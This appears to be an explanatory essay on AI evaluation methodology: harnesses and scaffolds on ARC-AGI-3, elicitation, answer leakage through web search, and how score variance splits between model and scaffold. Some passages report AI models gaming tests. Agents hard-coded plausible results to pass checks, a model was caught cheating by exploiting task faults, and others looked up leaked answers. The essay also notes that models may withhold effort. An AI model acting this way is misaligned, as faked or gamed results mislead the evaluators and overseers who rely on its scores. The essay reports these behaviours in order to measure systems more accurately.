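Fable leads with the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the Provider Adapter, so which model is "better at ARC-AGI-3" depends on the test conditions. The results list makes this hard to see because it puts Sol's 7.78% from the Standard harness in the same column as GPT-6.2's 100% from the Provider Adapter.

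### Is the minimal interface fair?

ARC Prize tests every model through the same minimal interface, partly so that better software isn't mistaken for a better model. It also wants to measure how close AI is to general intelligence, and believes that a general system should work with a plain interface and no special help. It expects the best general ideas from scaffolds to be built into models anyway. For example, researchers first used prompts to get models to reason step by step, and companies later trained models to do it.

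The results since March support part of this argument. Scores with the Standard harness rose from under 1% to 81.2%, so a model can do well without retained reasoning. The leading models' scores also still differ with the Standard harness, while they are nearly equal with the Provider Adapter. Testers can read the notes kept with the Standard harness, such as Astra's record of a game's state in its own compact notation, but they can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves.

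OpenAI objects that its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that few customers use them without it. An identical interface can also disadvantage some models more than others, just as a handwritten exam disadvantages slow writers. The November differences, from 16.5 to 47.7 points, could reflect this uneven disadvantage or a real difference in how well the models take notes, and the scores alone can't separate the two.

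ARC Prize responds that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the context management its developer built for it. That seems right, and ARC Prize now reports both scores. But the Provider Adapter score is probably better evidence of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because a low Standard score could mean either that the model never understood the game or that it understood and then lost its conclusions.

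### Applying the accommodation test

The first step of the accommodation test is to ask whether an aid performs a skill that the evaluation is meant to measure. ARC Prize names four such skills: exploring, modelling how the game works, working out the goal, and planning and carrying out a solution. The table applies the accommodation test to the claim that a model can learn and win an unfamiliar game by itself.

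| Setting | What it does | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Retained reasoning | Gives the model its own earlier conclusions | Accommodation |
| Compaction | Shortens the record of the game | Accommodation if the tested model writes the summary; modification if a stronger model does |
| Code execution | Lets the model write programs that search for solutions | Modification, unless the claim covers the model with code |
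| Web search | Could find someone else's solution to a public game | Modification |
| Advice on strategy | Supplies some of the exploring or planning | Modification |
| Replay of human moves | Plays the game for the model | Modification |

The judgement on retained reasoning would change if the construct included taking good notes. A tester interested in how models hand work over to one another might want to measure note-taking, and would then have reason to remove the private reasoning.

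The later steps use scores to check the first. In the earlier mathematics example, an AI solver brought almost every student to the same level, a sign that the solver was answering the problems. The leading models' Provider Adapter scores are also close, between 97.5% and 100%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same two kinds of setting, reached only 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the semi-private ones. Although the games differ, a gap that large suggests that the settings alone don't produce the high scores. The leading scores are probably close because those models are near the maximum score.

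Code execution is a harder case. ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves made in the game, so a model can simulate thousands of moves in a program without using any actions. ARC Prize also ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Astra wrote these programs itself, so they are evidence of its ability to model a game. But the programs did much of the planning, and ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

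### Scaffolds written for the benchmark

Retained reasoning and compaction are general settings, which developers use for programming, research and long conversations. A scaffold can also contain a developer's ideas about one test. In the extreme case, ARC Prize released a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. That score does not measure the model's ability, which is one reason ARC Prize keeps public scores off its official leaderboard.

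Less extreme scaffolds can also help in some games and not others. ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds with three public games in mind, then tried the scaffolds on the full public set, most of which the researchers hadn't seen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 with the Duke harness and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

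ARC Prize concludes that success on games a designer has seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. These two games are weak evidence for that, because neither was among the three the researchers worked from, yet the harness still worked on TR87. The contrast between them better supports a narrower conclusion, that a harness can supply what one game requires and be useless in another. It also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send moves, so its 0% on TR87 without the harness didn't come from the format.

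Schema, a scaffold by Zeng and colleagues, has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's original setup and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Although the model writes the rules, the developers chose the method, which closely matches what ARC-AGI-3 tests. The method may still be useful elsewhere, and the paper *Schema* (2026) also evaluates it on two other benchmarks.

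General software can produce gains as large as those from a scaffold built for the benchmark. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached that score with the developers' own open-source agent kit, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The size of a gain therefore doesn't show whether a scaffold is specific to the benchmark.

A more direct way to find out is to run the same scaffold unchanged on different kinds of task, as Rodionov (2026) does in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*. The experiments used a Codex-based agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of labyrinths called AGI Maze, and practical command-line tasks. In one version, a changed instruction encouraged the agent to stop and report when it was stuck, and a script then reminded it of the goal and let it continue. This raised ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1.37 to 7.29 points across four combinations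 of model and reasoning level, and raised labyrinth scores in seven of eight comparisons, but made little consistent difference on the command-line tasks. The instruction helped more on some tests than on others even though it contains nothing about any of them.

An agent that Rodionov had designed for ARC-AGI-3 did even better. To find out why, Rodionov gave the general agent one benchmark-specific feature, a script that restarts the game after a loss. This closed about 34% to 60% of the gap, although the general agent could already restart the game and had instructions on when to do so. A benchmark-specific scaffold can therefore raise scores by reliably doing something the model sometimes fails to do, without supplying new facts about the games. The better-performing agents also used more tokens, and the experiments don't separate the effect of the extra tokens from the effect of better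 control.

### A sequence of test conditions

To find out what each setting contributes, a tester can start with a minimal setup and change one setting at a time, keeping the model version, reasoning level and tasks the same. The table gives a sequence for tasks with many steps.

| Step | Change from the previous step | What a gain would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: a short shared prompt and a record of past actions and visible replies | (Starting point) |
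| 2 | Keep the private reasoning | The model had been losing its own conclusions |
| 3 | Summarise old context instead of dropping it | Early information matters later in the task |
| 4 | Add general tools, such as code and files | The model can make use of outside computation |
| 5 | Add general control, such as reminders to continue | The model had been stopping early or losing track |
| 6 | Add instructions and control written for this kind of task | The developer's knowledge of the task helps |
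| 7 | Allow reruns, with a fixed rule for choosing the result | Results vary, and the rule can pick out better ones |
| 8 | Add whatever else users will have, such as live data, filters and human checks | The product or its users improve on the model's output |

Sol's three public scores cover only parts of this sequence. The 13.3% score corresponds to step 1 and the 38.3% score to step 3. The setup that scored 95.35% added code, a method of working and selective reruns together, so we can't tell from these scores which of them produced the last 57 points.

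Later steps usually use more computation, and the resulting gains can be mistaken for the benefit of a better scaffold. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), a study of scaffolds that change as the agent plays, controls for this with an agent that keeps a fixed scaffold but may go on playing and revising its strategy until its budget runs out. If an agent with a changing scaffold does better on the same budget, extra attempts alone don't explain the difference. A tester can use the same control at any step in the table.

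Detecting small gains also requires repeated runs. Suppose a system scores 58% at step 2 and 60% at step 3, and that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. With one run of each, the standard error of the difference is about 5.7 points, so the 2-point gain could easily be chance. Even nine runs of each would only reduce the standard error to about 1.9 points, which is nearly as large as the gain.

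Few testers can afford the whole sequence for an expensive model. At $20,000 a run, running each of the eight steps three times would cost $480,000, and Astra's results suggest repeating at least some steps at a second reasoning level. A hospital choosing a product could run step 8 and skip most of the others. A research group comparing models could run steps 1 and 3, which correspond roughly to ARC Prize's two harnesses, and add step 2 if it needs to know whether retained reasoning or compaction made the difference.

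## Drawing out a model's ability without adding to it

After defining the system under test, the tester has to get it to show what it can do, which is called elicitation. A confusing instruction or a broken tool can hide an ability that the model has if the tester does too little to elicit it. If the tester does too much, part of the score can come from something other than the model's ability, such as an answer key that the model found online or a method that the tester worked out from the test questions.

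### Maximum and typical performance

Psychologists distinguish what people can do when they try their hardest (maximum performance) from what they usually do (typical performance). For example, a typist might reach 90 words a minute in a job test but average 55 at her desk. Likewise, a model may score much higher after weeks of expert elicitation than it does with ordinary customers. A regulator checking whether a model crosses a danger threshold needs to know its maximum performance, while a hospital buying a product usually needs to know its typical performance.

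A test shows people's maximum performance only if they try. A pupil whose marks don't count may skip the hard questions, and a small prize could raise her score without teaching her anything. Models sometimes submit an unchecked answer with most of their tokens unused. In guidance for evaluators, METR (2024) suggests telling the model how many tokens remain and reminding it to check its work. These prompts can raise the score without supplying any of the answer.

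Coaching can help a pupil show what she knows, or it can distort her score. A pupil who practises filling in the answer sheet will make fewer mistakes that have nothing to do with the subject. If her teacher drills her on the questions in the exam, her score rises but she may know little else. Gulliksen judged coaching by whether the pupil also did better in school, and the same test works for models. A new prompt or scaffold that raises the score on one set of tasks should also help on fresh tasks that need the same ability.

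### Deciding which failures to fix

METR's guidance asks evaluators to read the transcripts of failed runs and sort the failures into three types.

| Type of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a simple repair works on almost any task | A bug cuts off part of the task instructions | Repair it whenever it appears, even in the final test |
| Real: there is no obvious repair | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to improve it on practice tasks, but let failures in the final test stand |
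| Tradeoff: a repair helps on some tasks and hurts on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Find a compromise on practice tasks, or decide beforehand to repair it in the final test too |

Mistakes in sorting real failures from spurious ones can bias the score in either direction. If an evaluator treats a failure caused by a bug as real, the score is too low. METR warns that treating real failures as spurious can overestimate a model's ability. This risk is greatest when the evaluator counts a spurious failure as a success, which the guidance allows. Repairing the fault and running the task again is safer, because the model might have failed later for another reason.

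METR based these categories on experience and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It hadn't tested whether the types of failure are distinct or respond to repairs as expected.

### Getting the setup to work

An evaluator should begin with development tasks, which resemble the test tasks but don't count towards the final score, and use them first to find faults in formatting and tools. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs in total, and used a language model to search some of the logs for problems. On three benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. The obstacles may not have caused all of those failures, since an agent can recover from a crash and then make an unrelated mistake.

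Contradictory instructions can also hide ability. The instructions in AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, were to leave the answer blank if the agent couldn't find the information. But the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer in that case and mark a separate field "false". Some models wrote their reason for not answering in the answer field, which lowered their scores. An evaluator who read only the scores might have concluded that these models were bad at research.

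Next, the evaluator tries several scaffolds on the development tasks, since the most polished product isn't necessarily the best choice. In February 2026, METR compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

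METR's ReAct scaffold is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe has copies of the model propose and rate several actions, then carries out the highest-rated one. METR estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the result on many random resamples of the data. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

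A person usually checks on the work of Claude Code and Codex, but nobody did so in METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with an offer to do more, as if a user were there to accept it. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. It rescored those runs; otherwise, the errors would have made the commercial scaffolds look worse than they were.

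METR's comparison covers only two models and one set of software tasks, so it doesn't show that scaffolds rarely matter. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that the choice of scaffold changed one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants.

### Raising the budget until scores level off

METR checked whether a token budget was large enough by plotting the score against the number of tokens used, counting any run unfinished at a given point as a failure. If the curve is still rising at the limit, a larger budget may help. A sudden rise just before the limit may mean the model is rushing to submit. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR reran the model with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

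Other evaluators have found large gains from bigger token budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They allowed far more tokens than usual, summarised old context when it grew too long, and let the models submit repeatedly. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) and TerminalBench (command-line work) kept rising well past the usual budgets.

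These results are compatible with METR's. Published tests on Humanity's Last Exam typically allow about 64,000 tokens per question, and McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million. METR started at 8 million, so its curve may have been nearly flat before the increase. The tasks also differ, and McFadyen and colleagues' gains came partly from the repeated submissions.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. If an evaluator keeps an old, small budget so that scores are comparable from year to year, they may increasingly understate progress. Testing every model over the same wide range of budgets keeps the comparison fair and still shows the improvement.

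A curve can flatten before the model reaches its limit, because the scaffold may cap the number of steps or lose early information, making extra tokens useless. More reasoning can also make results worse. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy, so evaluators should choose this setting on the development tasks too.

### Freezing the setup

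Once the obvious faults are fixed and further changes bring little improvement, the evaluator freezes the scaffold, prompts, budget and scoring rules, then runs the held-out tasks, which nobody used while adjusting the setup. If a fault still turns up, such as a website that has gone offline, the evaluator can repair it and rerun the affected tasks under a rule fixed in advance, but shouldn't start improving the prompts again.

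METR lists several warning signs in the results. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 in six runs of the same task, the instructions may be ambiguous or the software may sometimes crash. If scores are much higher on the development tasks than on the held-out tasks, the evaluator may have tuned the setup too closely to the development tasks.

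Evaluators can also be biased towards a low score. If a model that scores above a danger threshold would need costly safeguards, its developer has a reason not to try hard to draw out its ability. METR therefore says that decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat shouldn't lower the total. It also suggests that an outside reviewer read the failed runs and check that the evaluators treated each failure correctly.

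### How large the gap can be

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) give an often-cited example of the elicitation gap in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems in open-source software. With a simple scaffold, the model solved about 33% of the problems. With the best public scaffold known to use it, the model solved 62.2%.

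Some of this 29-point difference probably comes from what the scaffold adds rather than from hidden ability. Pimpale and colleagues explain that the best scaffolds usually give a model more computation or more tools, and often build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug, writing tests and trying again. A programmer might follow the same steps in ordinary work, so prompting a model to follow them could be legitimate elicitation. Running the scaffold unchanged on other software tasks would show how much of the gain carries over.

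Pimpale and colleagues forecast that in January 2026 the gap between weak and strong elicitation would be 33 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 11 on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. They thought the Cybench gap was smaller probably because people had put much less work into that benchmark. A small measured gap can therefore simply mean that nobody has tried very hard to widen it.

It's also difficult to tell from published papers how hard the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 academic papers that tested language models, using an AI model to extract details from the abstracts and from 4,766 full texts. Only 21.2% of the full texts that tested reasoning-capable models disclosed whether reasoning was on, and only 5.6% of those that tested tool-capable models disclosed whether the model had any tools.

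Gringras and Salahshoor also report a median "publication elicitation gap" of 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. This gap measures how far the tested models were behind the best model available at the time of testing, which isn't an elicitation gap in the sense used here. Most papers didn't give the test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

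### Why a low score is only a lower bound

If a model fails 20 independent runs of a task, its success rate is probably below 14%, because a model with that rate would fail all 20 only about 5% of the time. But this limit applies only to the setup tested. If the scaffold was cutting off the instructions, fixing it might raise the success rate to 60%, and more runs of the faulty version might not reveal the problem. A model may also withhold effort, so that even a working setup understates its ability.

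Apart from sampling error, a score from genuine successes is a lower bound on what the model could achieve with better elicitation. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover likely improvements. A second team can check these claims by trying to beat the score.

### Finding the answers online

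The lower bound fails if the successes aren't genuine. A common problem is that a model with web search finds the test online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested systems that search the web over many steps before answering on six medical benchmarks, whose questions often appear on exam-preparation sites and forums.

Wang and colleagues looked for three levels of leakage in the logs. The mildest was a search result from a site that hosts benchmarks or exam questions, which they detected from the web address. The next was a page containing the test question without its answer, which they detected by matching long passages of text. The most serious was a page with both the question and the answer, which they used a language model to detect. On one benchmark, the language model found 83.3% of the answer leaks that people had identified,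 with no false positives.

When Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent, found a page with the answer to a question from the MedQA benchmark, its accuracy rose from 7.69% at that step to 89.74% at the next, across 39 such steps. The first figure slightly exaggerates the increase, because Wang and colleagues counted the agent as wrong if it hadn't proposed an answer yet. Just seeing a benchmark site in the search results didn't consistently help.

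The effect on the total score is smaller, because the agent would have answered some of the leaked questions correctly anyway. On the MedMCQA benchmark, the agent found explicit answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%, but leaving those questions out lowers its score only from 87% to about 85%. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the answers to 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so leakage can have added very little to its score. Still, the 99% is poor evidence that it can research a medical question whose answer isn't already online.

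Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated scores by up to 4 percentage points. The largest effect was on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the 77 questions with no sign of leakage. But the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149, which could have added at most 2 points. Much of the difference may be because the 77 questions were harder.

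Restricting search to a fixed collection of documents can reduce leakage, but the evaluator has to check what the collection contains. Valyu, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on 100 MedQA questions but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Wang and colleagues also recommend publishing search logs and limiting public access to test questions.

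After a leak, it is better to block the page and rerun the question than to count the answer as wrong. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after improved checks flagged 11 answers from the multi-agent version. With the leaks removed, the system still got 8 of them right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

### Shortcuts in the logs

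Models can also take shortcuts without web search. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that had written "plausible" results into their programs to pass automatic tests, without doing the calculation. An evaluator can't detect this from the score, because the program passes the tests either way, but the agent's log shows whether the agent ran the analysis or just typed in a number. Logs are response-process evidence for models, as chat logs and keystrokes are for students.

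Nobody can read thousands of long logs, so evaluators often have a language model flag suspicious ones, which they then check themselves. They should also read some of the unflagged logs to estimate how many shortcuts the language model misses. They should check successful runs as carefully as failed ones, because fixing only the faults that lowered the score will make it too high.

When cheating is common, the result can depend mostly on how the evaluator counts it. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with ReAct. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. The table shows how the estimated time horizon changed depending on how METR counted those runs.

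| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Evaluators could close the loopholes and run the tasks again, as Anthropic did with its leaks, though a capable model may find new loopholes. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

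### Tuning on the test

The tester can leak answers too. Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold from the official repository of TAU-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, included test items among the examples it showed the model. They had to discard runs they had already paid for.

Choosing the best of many setups on the test tasks can also inflate a score, even if the tester copies no answers. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on a test of 100 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each task with any of the prompts. Each prompt's score will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, although none of the prompts is better than the others. On 100 new tasks, the winning prompt's expected score is 50%.

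The same thing happens more slowly when a public benchmark stays in use for years. Each team copies the scaffolds that have done well and adds its own changes, so the whole field is in effect tuning on the test. Even a team that never looks at the answers can benefit from this, which is a good reason to keep some tasks private and replace them from time to time.

### When any of five tries counts

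In the earlier example, a model that solved a problem on 30% of its tries had an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent tries. In general, with a success rate of $p$ per try and $k$ tries,

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

This formula applies to one task. A benchmark average of 30% can produce very different results, depending on how the successes are spread over the tasks.

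| How the 30% average arises | Score if any of five tries counts |
|---|---|
| The model has a 30% chance on every task | 83% |
| It has a 60% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest | 49% |
| It always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest | 30% |

To find out which case applies, an evaluator has to run each task several times and keep each task's results separate. Putting the benchmark average into the formula can give a score far above what the model would achieve.

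The 83% also applies only if someone can recognise the right answer. A programmer may have tests that show whether the code works, but a patient who receives five different diagnoses can't tell which is correct. If she picks one at random, her chance of being right is still 30%. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 20% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. With five tries, the user gets a right answer 64% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. The rest of the time, the checker rejects all five.

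Telling the model whether each attempt was correct helps it even more. On a question with four options, anyone who hears "wrong" after each mistake will get the answer by the fourth try. McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, perhaps for this reason. They also ran each model both with feedback on whether its submissions were correct and with only a confirmation that they had been saved. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks.

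Whether to allow this help depends on the situation the score should predict. Someone trying to break into a computer system can often try again and can see when an attempt has worked, so a security evaluator has good reason to allow repeated tries with feedback. A hospital that will use the model's first answer should look at its success rate on a single try.

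## Dividing a score between model and scaffold

Changing one setting at a time shows how much each setting helps one model, but the same setting may help another model more, less or not at all. A tester has to run several models with several scaffolds to find out how much of the difference between scores comes from the models and how much from the scaffolds.

### Every model with every scaffold

In a full factorial design, every model runs with every scaffold on the same tasks. Here is an invented example with two of each.

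| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 62 | 61 |
| Average | 55 | 66 | 60.5 |

Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, splits each score into parts:

$$\text{score}_{ms} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + (\alpha\beta)_{ms} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$'s average is from it, and $\beta_s$ is the same for scaffold $s$. The interaction $(\alpha\beta)_{ms}$ is the effect specific to that pairing, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, the variation between repeated runs. For model A with scaffold 2, the first three terms give 60.5 − 0.5 + 5.5 = 65.5. The actual score is 70, so the interaction is 4.5, ignoring noise for now. Squaring each effect and summing over the four scores gives the variance shares.

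| Source | Effect in points | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | ±0.5 | 4 × 0.5² = 1 | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | ±5.5 | 4 × 5.5² = 121 | 59.6% |
| Interaction | ±4.5 | 4 × 4.5² = 81 | 39.9% |

Model B leads by 10 points with scaffold 1 and model A leads by 8 with scaffold 2, so the choice of model matters even though the model's share is only 0.5%. The share is small because the two leads nearly cancel when the scores are averaged across scaffolds.

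Suppose a company switches from model B on scaffold 1 (60) to model A on scaffold 2 (70) and wants to know what produced the 10-point gain. If it changes the model first, the score falls to 50, then rises to 70 with the new scaffold. If it changes the scaffold first, the score rises to 62, then to 70 with the new model. So the new model lowers the score by 10 points or raises it by 8, depending on the order. If A had scored 50 on scaffold 1 and 61 on scaffold 2, and B had scored 51 and 62, the model and scaffold would not interact, and B would score 1 point higher than A on either scaffold. In the company's case, the interaction is too strong to credit the model with a single share of the gain.

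With only one run of each pairing, the tester can't separate the interaction from noise. In the example, scaffold 2 adds 20 points for A and 2 for B, a difference of 18. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of that difference is 6, so the interaction is probably real. A difference of 6 points could easily be chance, and the tester would need repeated runs to find out.

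### Scaffolds as a source of error

Educational testers had a similar problem long before AI agents. A student's essay mark depends partly on which question she gets and who marks it. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, treats such conditions as sources of error and estimates how much each contributes. The tester first decides what the score should describe, then asks how much that score would change with other, equally acceptable questions and markers.

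For AI models, the conditions include tasks and scaffolds. If the aim is to rank models, and $n_t$ tasks and $n_s$ scaffolds contribute equally to each model's average, then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MT}/n_t + \sigma^2_{MS}/n_s + \sigma^2_e/(n_t n_s)}$$

$\sigma^2_M$ is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. $\sigma^2_{MT}$ and $\sigma^2_{MS}$ are the variances from the interactions of models with tasks and with scaffolds, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the residual variance. The formula omits the effect of a scaffold that raises every model's score by the same amount, because that effect doesn't change the ranking. It does matter when someone compares a score with a fixed threshold. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to language models, uses "relative error" for error in ranking models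 and "absolute error" for error in comparing a score with a threshold.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the four variances are 4, 50, 6 and 200 in the order above. A tester with 600 runs per model could use 300 tasks with two scaffolds, for a reliability of 0.53, or 100 tasks with six scaffolds, for 0.69. With only two scaffolds, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability to just 4/(4 + 3), or 0.57, because more tasks don't reduce the error from using so few scaffolds.

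Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found the same limit in real data from nearly 30,000 attempts at tasks from the nine benchmarks on Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Rankings of model-scaffold pairs had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves. Unlimited further tasks of the same kind would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. If the aim is to rank models on agent tasks in general, spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would help more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

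These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. They also depend on which models are compared, because similar models are harder to rank reliably. Small samples can make such an analysis almost useless. For example, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated a reliability of 0.25 from five models, four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks, but the 95% interval ran from 0.00 to 0.88.

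### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace preregistered hypotheses and ran a full factorial experiment on the two easier levels of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Five models attempted 139 questions three times with each of three scaffolds. One was the simple ReAct loop. In another, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model plans, carries out the plan, then checks the answer and sends it back if necessary. In the third, the model makes one plan and carries it out. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished without a software error.

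The table gives accuracy on the harder of the two levels, leaving out runs affected by the main software fault.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

A different model scores highest with each scaffold: GPT-5.5 with ReAct, Opus with Planner-Actor-Rater, and Gemini with the single plan. The largest gap between scaffolds for any one model is 28 points, for Opus. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier level, the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder level, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, with no steady decline.

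Much of Opus's 28-point gap could come from the tools, because ReAct had a web browser where the other scaffolds had web search, and it had no text editor. The two scaffolds with identical tools gave Opus nearly the same score. Haiku's 26-point gap is better evidence that a scaffold's structure matters, because it is between those two scaffolds.

Reasoning was also turned off for every model. This keeps the comparison fair, but a model that can reason before each action may have less need for a separate planning step, so the results may not apply to models as people now use them.

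The software fault ended 314 runs, all with Anthropic's models and the two more structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures cuts Opus's gap from 28 points to 14. The 14-point figure is probably too low, since the fault had nothing to do with the model's ability. But the fault tended to occur after the software had trimmed a long record, so the lost runs may have been harder than average. Leaving them out may therefore exaggerate the gap.

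Starace doesn't report variance shares, so the table below gives shares calculated from the accuracy figures for the harder level, with and without Haiku, the weakest model. The interaction column includes noise.

| Models | Faulty runs | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Left out | 75% | 13% | 13% |
| All five | Counted as failures | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| Without Haiku | Left out | 24% | 54% | 22% |
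| Without Haiku | Counted as failures | 75% | 17% | 8% |

The model's share of the variance ranges from 24% to 89% in the same experiment, depending on two decisions that a careful analyst could make either way. Including a very weak model increases the variance between models, which makes scaffolds seem less important even if their effect on every other model is unchanged. A variance share therefore applies to a particular set of models and scaffolds, and readers can't interpret it without knowing which ones were included.

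### Scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to study price-performance, the score a system reaches for a given cost. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They also concluded that scaffolds explained more of the variation in their data than models did.

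To reach that conclusion, they first predicted scores (in log-odds) from each run's cost and benchmark, which together explained about 52% of the variance after adjusting for the number of predictors. They then added the identity of either the model or the scaffold, and the scaffold improved the prediction more.

Most scaffolds on the leaderboard appear on only one benchmark, so a scaffold may score high because its benchmark is easy. Gundlach and colleagues included the benchmark first to remove differences in average difficulty. But the analysis still treats models and scaffolds differently, because a scaffold that runs on one benchmark gets an effect fitted to that benchmark, while a model gets a single effect for all of them. If a model is good at programming and poor at browsing, those strengths and weaknesses largely cancel in its single effect, which lowers the variance that models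 can explain.

The results also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared specialist scaffolds with the leaderboard's general-purpose one, in which the model acts only by writing Python code. They acknowledge that many of the specialist scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools. The same scaffolds would look worse against a stronger general-purpose one.

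Hardy and colleagues used a larger set of results from the same leaderboard and estimated the effects of models, scaffolds, benchmarks and their interactions together. They found no evidence either way on whether models or scaffolds varied more overall. But they estimated an 84% probability that changing the scaffold had more effect than changing the model on which tasks a system solved. Two scaffolds can therefore have the same average score and still succeed on different tasks.

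### When most combinations are missing

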